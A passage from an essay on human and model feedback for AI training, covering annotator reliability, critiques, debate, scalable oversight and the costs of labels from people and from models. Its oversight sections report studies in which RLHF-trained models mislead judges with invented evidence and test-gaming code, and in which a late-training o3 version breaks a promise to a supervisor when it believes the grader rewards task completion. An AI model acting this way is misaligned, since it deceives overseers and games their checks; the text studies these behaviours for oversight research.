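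The best reply to the paper is that feedback can be useful even if it does not come from a settled opinion. Someone who would choose answer A on three days out of four has a weak preference, and the Bradley-Terry formula represents it as one. If someone has no view and picks at random, the choice adds noise, which does little harm at ordinary rates. A developer can add a term for each annotator's reliability, as Dawid and Skene did for doctors, without first deciding what counts as a real preference.

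Ghafouri and colleagues answer that such models cannot distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to wording or to the order of the answers, and that a model should not learn such reactions. They are right that these reactions would matter, because they would introduce systematic bias rather than noise. Their evidence for this bias, the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves, is the weakest part of the paper. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing people with low agreement did not produce a better one for summaries.

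Their cheapest proposal is to show people some items twice, which is worth adopting whoever is right. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Rewording some items or swapping the order of the answers will also show whether presentation affects the ratings. None of these checks will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind". To catch that misunderstanding, someone has to ask annotators what they think the word means, as Stiennon and colleagues could do in their chatroom.

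## When people cannot tell whether an answer is right

Premise 6, that people approve of what the developer wants, is hardest to make true when the developer wants correct answers and the judges can't tell which ones are correct. Hurried labellers can slow down, and developers can instruct labellers to rate flattery lower, but neither helps a labeller who doesn't know enough to find the mistake.

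When people compare a right answer with a wrong one, the reward model will score the right one higher if they pick it more than half the time. If they pick it exactly half the time, their choices carry no information about which is right. If they pick it less than half the time, the wrong answer gets the higher score. More judges or comparisons will not correct this, just as a majority vote gets worse with more workers when *p* is below one half. Optimisation can then magnify the error, as it does with flattery.

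### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes people's judgments less accurate. They used two tasks with gold answers that the judges did not see. In one, a model read a passage several thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

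For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, judges had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

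| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models themselves barely became more accurate. In the first row, the judges ended up with an accuracy of 41.5%, worse than a coin toss. If that accuracy applied equally to every question, a majority of three judges would be right only 37% of the time. A developer who knew this could reverse the verdicts, but would need gold answers to discover it.

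The judges kept trying after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the answers had changed. The model's arguments for wrong answers had often contradicted themselves before RLHF, but afterwards they were consistent and cited evidence that was selective or invented but plausible. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the sort of test a judge would write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and its errors were easier to catch.

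When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled judges far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the earlier reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made the model more misleading.

Three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, though, and the gold answers for the reading task came from people with no time limit. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones here, given enough time. The models were also small, at 7 billion parameters. The experiment shows how judges come to approve wrong answers when they have less time than the task needs. Judges with too little knowledge would probably have the same trouble, and more time might not help them.

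### Models that side with the grader

A model that aims at correct answers behaves the same as one that aims at its grader's approval, as long as the grader can recognise a correct answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, papers and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing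 tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader supposedly wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, it wrote that the leadership counts any broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it gave up, and decided to break the promise. The researchers chose that transcript for its clarity, but the pattern also appeared in a second honesty test. Later versions also tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did on matters of pure style, such as single or double quotation marks, though the size of the difference varied between tests.

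An automated scorer, not a person, did the grading in this study, and the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the same tendency would be a problem for human feedback. A model that optimizes for approval will do good work where its judges can check it, so good results on those tasks are weak evidence of how well it does on tasks they can't check.

### Having a model point out the flaws

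Checking a specific complaint about an answer is usually easier than finding the fault yourself. A developer can therefore have a model write critiques of an answer and have people decide which are right.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labellers to list the flaws in short summaries of long texts. Those who saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws. To check whether labellers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the critiques did little to make people accept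 bad complaints.

Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models close this gap.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested models that critique code written by ChatGPT. To have known errors to check the critiques against, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They spent about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. A model trained as a critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless".

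The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited a critic's draft, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

However, a contractor had understood every inserted bug well enough to write it. The experiment shows that critics help people notice mistakes they can recognise once someone points them out, but it can't show what happens with mistakes people wouldn't recognise even then.

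### Debate

A critique may itself be wrong, so someone should be able to answer it. In debate, proposed in 2018, models argue over an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Its proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, so the judge only has to follow the argument.

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped most when the judge could not see the passage that the question was about, so some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the passage rather than from better judgment. Some studies also compared debate with a single adviser assigned to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made it easy for debate to do better.

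Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages by showing the judge the whole problem and having the adviser argue for an answer it had produced. In the debate version, a critic also stated whether it agreed with the answer and why. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and all the judges were language models weaker than the debaters.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often after hearing from the critic, treating the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. This may explain why debate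 didn't help, but five pairings are too few to confirm it.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. One independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower price, so in this experiment debate added little to the critique method that Saunders and colleagues had tested on people.

### Questioning the model

People can also question the model themselves. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. This suggested that ordinary people could get more out of a model than it gave when asked directly.

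Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found a more ordinary explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, longer exchanges with the model did not go with better answers. People who ended up with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

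A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can do better than either would alone. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is equally accurate on those questions and the rest. Together they will get 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%. If the model improves to 95%, they will get 96%, so the person adds one percentage point instead of five. The person adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

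The message counts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and on Bowman's other task, reading comprehension, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on subjects where few participants would know anything the model didn't: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

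In Study 1, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to the model. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which was meant to stop them from settling on an answer too early. In Study 2, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list from the model of points to look up. Ten more people did the research without seeing any answer from the model.

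| Who answered | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 55% | 73% (ten people, with web search) |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and the extra aid | 73% (arguments for both answers) | 73% (points to look up) |
| The model alone | 75% | 75% |

Neither aid produced a significant overall gain, and no group beat the model. Participants in Study 2, who each earned at least $840, scored slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

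Participants in Study 1 successfully checked the model more often than the totals show. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions that participants saw, and people got 72 of those right. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 40, the participant caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. But people also failed to accept about 100 of the model's correct answers. Questioning a model improves accuracy only if it removes more errors than it adds, and a better model gives people more correct answers to reject by mistake.

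When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments for both answers were right more often than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but its result matches earlier ones with language models as judges. A developer who mainly fears accepting a wrong answer might want to show people these arguments, even though doing so doesn't raise overall accuracy.

In Study 2, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who checks these and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more. The second wave of participants showed the same pattern even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer.

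The points to look up may just have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert to something useful. The group that did not see the model's answers had only ten members, too few to compare with the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, so choosing the right judges may matter more than any of these aids.

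### When a person adds something

A much larger body of evidence suggests the same thing. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This average loss disappeared when the reviewers counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. Results also varied by task, and combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content.

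The most important factor for supervision was whether people or the AI system were more accurate on their own. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate, but adding a person usually made the system's results worse when the system was more accurate.

This comparison is demanding because a combination can beat people working alone and still count as a loss. In Study 1, talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to about 71%, still below the model's 75%. The comparison is still the right one for a developer, who already has the model's answers and needs to know whether paying someone to judge them makes them any more accurate.

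The reviewers' pattern fits the other experiments. The contractors who edited a critic's drafts improved on them because they knew enough to spot many of the imaginary bugs. Recchia and colleagues' participants mostly had no knowledge to add to what the model provided.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Even when no one can answer a question, many people may each know a small part of the answer. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed how to measure a model's accuracy from judgments like this.

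Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks only whether the correct answer is in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the developer chose the specialist at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

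If the model has picked a wrong answer, there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that this is the one the specialist rules out. So the developer can count how often the model picks a ruled-out answer and multiply by *K* − 1 to estimate how often it is wrong. If $\hat{q}$ is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out answer, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

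For 1,000 patients, each with one of four possible diseases, about 250 of the specialists will say "yes" and 750 will say "no", which leaves those 750 patients undiagnosed. If the model chose the ruled-out disease for 60 of the 750, or 8%, its error rate is about 3 × 8%, or 24%, and its accuracy is about 76%. The formula gives the same result, since 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76.

A "no" carries less information than a full diagnosis. To match the precision of a given number of ordinary labels, the developer needs

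$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many, where *A* is the model's accuracy. That is 3.6 times as many in this example, and 11.5 times with ten possible diseases. The 250 "yes" answers help, however. Combining both kinds gives a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if someone had diagnosed all 1,000 patients.

Yin and colleagues report that the estimate worked on medical and financial questions. They also used it instead of true accuracy to choose between designs for an AI agent, which improved the agent's results.

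The method depends on specialists being right about their own fields. Suppose they miss their own disease in 10% of the patients who have it. That adds 25 patients whose true disease a specialist has ruled out. The model correctly chose that disease for about 19 of them, and these answers now count as errors. The formula triples the share of apparent errors, so the estimate falls from 76% to 69%. If specialists instead miss the disease mainly in patients whom the model also misdiagnoses, the estimate comes out too high, because avoiding the correct disease counts in the model's favor.

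It also needs a fixed list of answers, each of which falls within somebody's field. A diagnosis can meet that condition, but a long research report usually can't. The report may combine two fields incorrectly even though a specialist in each would find nothing wrong with their own part.

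## Labels from people compared with labels from models

Paying people to label data makes sense only if they add something to what a model can already do. One premise is that people do the task better than the available model. This has been in doubt since early 2023 for sorting short texts into categories.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT, Mechanical Turk workers and trained political science students the same instructions for labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The questions included whether a text was about content moderation and which of fourteen policy frames it used. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

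"Accurate" here meant agreeing with the students, and only on texts where two students had agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest ones. On the yes-or-no question about content moderation, ChatGPT scored only 70% on the older tweets and 59% on a new set from 2023. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two workers, but this doesn't show that its labels were correct, since a model can make the same mistakes in both runs.

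Two workers labelled each tweet, too few for a majority vote, so ChatGPT was compared with individual workers. A majority vote can be much better than a single worker's label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled German-language material from TikTok for hate speech and agreed with each other only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.47. An expert who had not seen their labels agreed with the majority much more closely, with a kappa of 0.73. The expert and the majority gave the same label to 88.3% of 120 items, and to 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous.

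Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, replied to Gilardi and colleagues in *Beware the Hype* (2023) that ChatGPT had not replaced human annotators. The Gilardi study supports this in one respect, since people had produced the reference labels used to check the answers.

### Fourteen tasks and thirteen models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared labels from models and people without using an answer key. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns gun control, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled all the texts. So did the three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, working separately and using the same written instructions (the codebook) as the models. If a model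 applies a codebook as well as a person does, it should agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

| | Seven tasks where the coders agreed more | Seven tasks where they agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| The three coders with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with the coders, leaving out the oldest model (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matching one coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
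| Models matching one coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, approached or exceeded the human level. The models also had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. They disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts where the coders split as on texts where the coders were unanimous.

Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers, gave each person 20 texts from one task, and disabled copying and pasting to discourage the use of chatbots. The workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did on both groups of tasks. Like the models, they disagreed more about the texts that divided the coders.

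If everyone has difficulty with the same texts, the cause may be the texts or the codebook. To test this, the researchers rewrote the codebook for one of the worst tasks, which was to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with the coders more than before, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

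Some of the coders' improvement may have come from writing the new rules and having already seen the texts. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement suggests that the rules helped. Although this was only one task, a developer whose model disagrees with the annotators should probably reread the instructions before replacing the model or the annotators.

The main comparison has limits too:

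- Agreement is not accuracy. On one task, whether a speech used emotive rhetoric, the coders' alpha was −0.02, no better than chance. Matching people on such a task proves nothing.
- The coders had no training or practice on the tasks and never discussed difficult cases. The researchers say that a properly trained team would probably agree more, which would set a higher standard for the models.
- GPT-5.5 helped to write the codebooks and was also one of the models tested, so the wording may have suited models. However, the main results held up on three studies that had their own detailed codebooks.
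- With only 100 texts per task, a few labels can change alpha a lot when one answer is rare.

Other studies from 2026 found similar but more mixed results. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) had people and models record how research papers describe their annotators. Two people gave identical answers 79.2% of the time, and the best model scored 79.9%. In a fairer comparison with individual people's unreconciled answers, a leading model matched 74.8%, although its alpha was slightly higher than the people's (0.602 against 0.585). *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concludes that models do not remove the difficulties of manual annotation. It recommends checking, for every new task, whether a model does better than trained non-experts.

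### Which labels train a better model?

Developers who want labels for training care more about how well the resulting model performs than about agreement. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had four kinds of annotator label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews: crowd workers from Prolific, students, an expert, and Gemma 3, a mid-sized open model from 2025. They trained other models on each set of labels and tested those models on 924 sentences that two experts had labelled.

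In the easier task, annotators chose a topic, such as food or service, and said whether the opinion was positive or negative. Who did the labelling made little difference, as the best and worst sets of labels gave scores less than 1.6 points apart for each model.

The harder task also required marking the exact phrase that the opinion was about. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Crowd labels | Student labels | Gemma 3's labels | Expert labels |
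|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (a small text generator) | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| MvP (the same generator with several prompts) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3, shown 50 labelled examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |

The expert's labels were best for three of the four models. The fourth, Gemma 3, did best when learning from its own labels. Crowd labels were always worst, partly because the vote kept a label only if most annotators had marked exactly the same phrase. If one worker marked "pizza", another "the pizza" and a third the whole clause, the label was dropped even though all three had found it.

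Gemma 3's labels were much more consistent across five runs than the students' labels were with each other (an F1 of 90, compared with 50), but they were only about as useful as the students' labels.

The experiment favours the expert somewhat. The test labels came from experts following the same guidelines, so a model trained on expert labels learned the conventions of the test, such as how much of a phrase to mark. The expert also started from existing labels and accepted 93% of them unchanged, which is much less work than labelling from scratch.

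The price of labels from a model depends on which model is used. Three crowd workers cost about £0.41 per sentence. Donhauser and colleagues put the cost of Gemma 3 at no more than about a quarter of a US cent, but estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro would have cost about 36 cents.

### When one model labels everything

Labels from a model can do much more damage than labels from people with the same error rate. Crowd workers have different habits, so some of their errors cancel, but a single model applies the same tendencies to every item. If it labels abusive jokes as harmless, it will do so throughout the dataset, and a model trained on those labels will learn to make the same mistake.

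Models' errors are correlated, as Kohli found with nine judges, so using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models and 34 Mechanical Turk workers label election posts for categories such as conspiracy and satire. The best combinations of models reached an average alpha of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the best sets of workers. Alpha measures agreement, so the higher figure could mean that the models are better at the task or that they share more mistakes. Measured against the workers' labels, the models found 68% of the satire and 90% of the speculation. Those figures don't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every post would score 100%.

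Crowd workers and models can each agree well among themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had both groups judge how long a person tweeting from a city would stay there: less than a day, up to a month, or longer. They discarded about 30% of the crowd's answers and kept removing the least reliable workers until the rest reached an average alpha of 0.68. They also dropped the two models that agreed least with the others. The crowd's combined label then matched the models' combined label on only 36% of tweets, below the 46% expected by chance given how often each group used each answer.

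The crowd and the models made different mistakes. For a tweet about supplies for a church's holiday Bible school, the crowd answered less than a day, probably the length of the visit to the church, while the models correctly labeled the author as living in the town. For a tweet by someone spending a birthday in quarantine in Manhattan, the models chose up to a month, because a quarantine lasts two weeks, while the crowd assumed that the author lived there. If most workers misread the question, as they did for the Bible school tweet, removing those who disagree with the majority does not help.

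### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A developer can measure a model's shared errors by having people label a random sample of the same items. The average human label in the sample, minus the average model label there, shows how far the model leans and in which direction. Adding that difference to the model's average over the whole dataset gives a corrected estimate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\bigr)$$

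Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for item *i*, $Y_i$ is the human label, *N* is the size of the dataset, and *S* is the random sample of *n* items. In 2023, Angelopoulos and others proposed a general version called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a platform wants to know what share of 100,000 comments is abusive, and a model flags 8% of them. People then check a random 1,000. They find 40 abusive comments that the model missed and 10 harmless ones that it flagged. The model's count for the sample is therefore 30 too low, or 3 percentage points, which brings the corrected estimate for all the comments to 11%.

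With 100,000 labels, the model's own estimate has a standard error of less than 0.1 points, but it is biased, and labelling another million comments would not move it towards 11%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 1.0, so adding the model's labels makes the estimate about as precise as one from 2,000 human labels.

That benefit disappears if the model makes too many mistakes, and even 90% accuracy can be too low for measuring something rare. In this example, once the model is wrong on more than about one comment in ten, the correction adds more noise than the model's labels remove, and the developer would do better to use the human sample alone.

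The method has two other weaknesses. It assumes that the people in the sample are right, so if they also miss abusive jokes, the estimate will leave them out. It also corrects an average without showing which of the other 99,000 labels are wrong. For training, a developer can correct the average loss in the same way, or look through the 40 missed comments for a pattern. If 30 of them are jokes, the developer can add guidance about abusive jokes to the instructions.

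Some texts have no right label, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a category's share as a range. If 250 of 1,000 texts clearly fit the category and another 100 could be labeled either way, the share is between 25% and 35%. Disagreement between models gives a first estimate of how many texts are ambiguous, and people correct it by judging a random sample, as with the abusive comments.

### Sending people only the hard items

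People can also label only the items that are difficult for models. A developer might pick these by the model's stated confidence. Nakamura and colleagues propose picking texts on which several models disagree, and they want people to use these texts mainly to find gaps in the codebook.

Routing improves labels less than it seems to, because people also disagree about the texts that models disagree about. Suppose the models agree on 80% of items and are right on 96% of those, but their majority is right on only 65% of the rest. Suppose also that people are right on 94% of the first group and 75% of the second.

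| Who labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models only | 89.8% |
| People only | 90.2% |
| Models, with people taking the items on which models disagree | 91.8% |

Routing is more accurate than both and needs only a fifth of the human labels. It would have reached 95.6% if people had been as accurate on the hard items as on the easy ones. The models are wrong on 4% of the items on which they agree, and no person sees those errors. A developer who routes items therefore still needs people to check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

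### Feedback without labellers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a model chooses the better of two answers instead of a person. The developer writes principles, such as preferring the answer that is less likely to help someone do harm. The model reads the principles, the prompt and both answers, then chooses one. The developer trains the reward model on these choices. Anthropic described an early version in 2022 in which a model judged harmlessness and people still judged helpfulness.

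The judge's choices cost so little that a developer can collect millions of them, and people put their effort into writing the principles instead. However, *Human or Synthetic?* found that adding more of these choices eventually stops helping.

The danger is again that the labels share the same error. If the judge favours long answers, optimisation will magnify that bias, as it does with labellers' preference for flattery. A group of labellers could have the same average bias, but a developer can at least hire different people and see whether it changes.

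RLAIF still needs someone to write principles. Researchers from Anthropic and other organisations went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which trains a model on labels of its own with no outside supervision. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It favours labels that make this sum large:

$$\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other examples and their labels})$$

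Each term is high if the model, given every other labelled example, assigns a high probability to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$. The method also penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The developer then trains the model on the resulting labels.

The researchers tested this method on checking solutions to maths problems, answering questions that invite common misconceptions, and judging which of two answers is more helpful. The method matched training on gold labels and beat training on crowd labels. They also used it to train a chat assistant, which did as well on average as one trained on the human labels a company would use in production, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

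That is strong evidence against premise 1 for tasks of this kind. However, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text before the search began, and calls the whole process semi-supervised. The search can bring out an idea the model already has, such as whether a proof is correct, but it can't discover a choice that somebody simply made, such as whether a particular platform allows jokes about politicians. Labels can also fit together perfectly and still be wrong if the model's misconceptions are consistent.

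### What people are paid for now

Developers now pay people mostly for what models can't supply. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a feature in The Verge, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He reports that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No similar check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write tests for such work.

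When a person sets the standard and a model applies it, the standard is usually a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. For a legal memo, a lawyer might give 5 points for spotting that the deadline to sue has passed and 3 for citing the right case, and take off 4 for citing an invented one. A model can then score thousands of attempts against the rubric, and the scores become the reward in training. If the lawyer takes three and a half hours at $100 an hour, the rubric costs $350, or 35 cents for each of 1,000 attempts.

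But reuse also spreads mistakes. Unlike a wrong label, which affects one example, a wrong line in a rubric affects every attempt a model marks with it. Some of the workers Dzieza describes grade other people's rubrics, presumably for this reason.

Others write ideal answers, or explain step by step how they reached one. Some write "stumpers", requests that current models fail. Teams of consultants or lawyers spend days inventing the emails, minutes and forecasts of an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres, so that another team can write tasks set there. Keeping only the tasks that models fail also tends to collect faulty rubrics, just as it collected faulty questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

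Recruiters advertise pay of $100 an hour or more for professionals, according to Malone (2026) in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for attorneys. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, so either most contractors earn far less than the lawyers or they get few hours. The science writer Horgan (2026), in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, quotes a Mercor email that also offers generalists work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model outputs.

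Worsening working conditions threaten the quality of the work labs pay for. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that demands rose while pay and time limits fell as projects went on. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, describes companies such as Mercor ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The expert turned off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to write a question they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. As a result, the expert judgment the lab was paying for came at least partly from models.

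Outsiders can't easily tell whether expert data are worth the money, because contracts forbid workers to describe what they do or for whom. The labs' large budgets show only that they expect a benefit. Donhauser and colleagues measured the benefit on a small scale. With the fine-tuned LLaMA model, replacing Gemma 3's labels with the expert's added 5.2 points on the hard task and 1.5 on the easy one. If an expert charged $100 an hour and needed a minute per sentence, labeling the 1,000 sentences would cost about $1,700, compared with $2.50 for Gemma 3. That could be a fair price for marking the right phrases, but few developers would pay it for labels of whether a diner liked the food.
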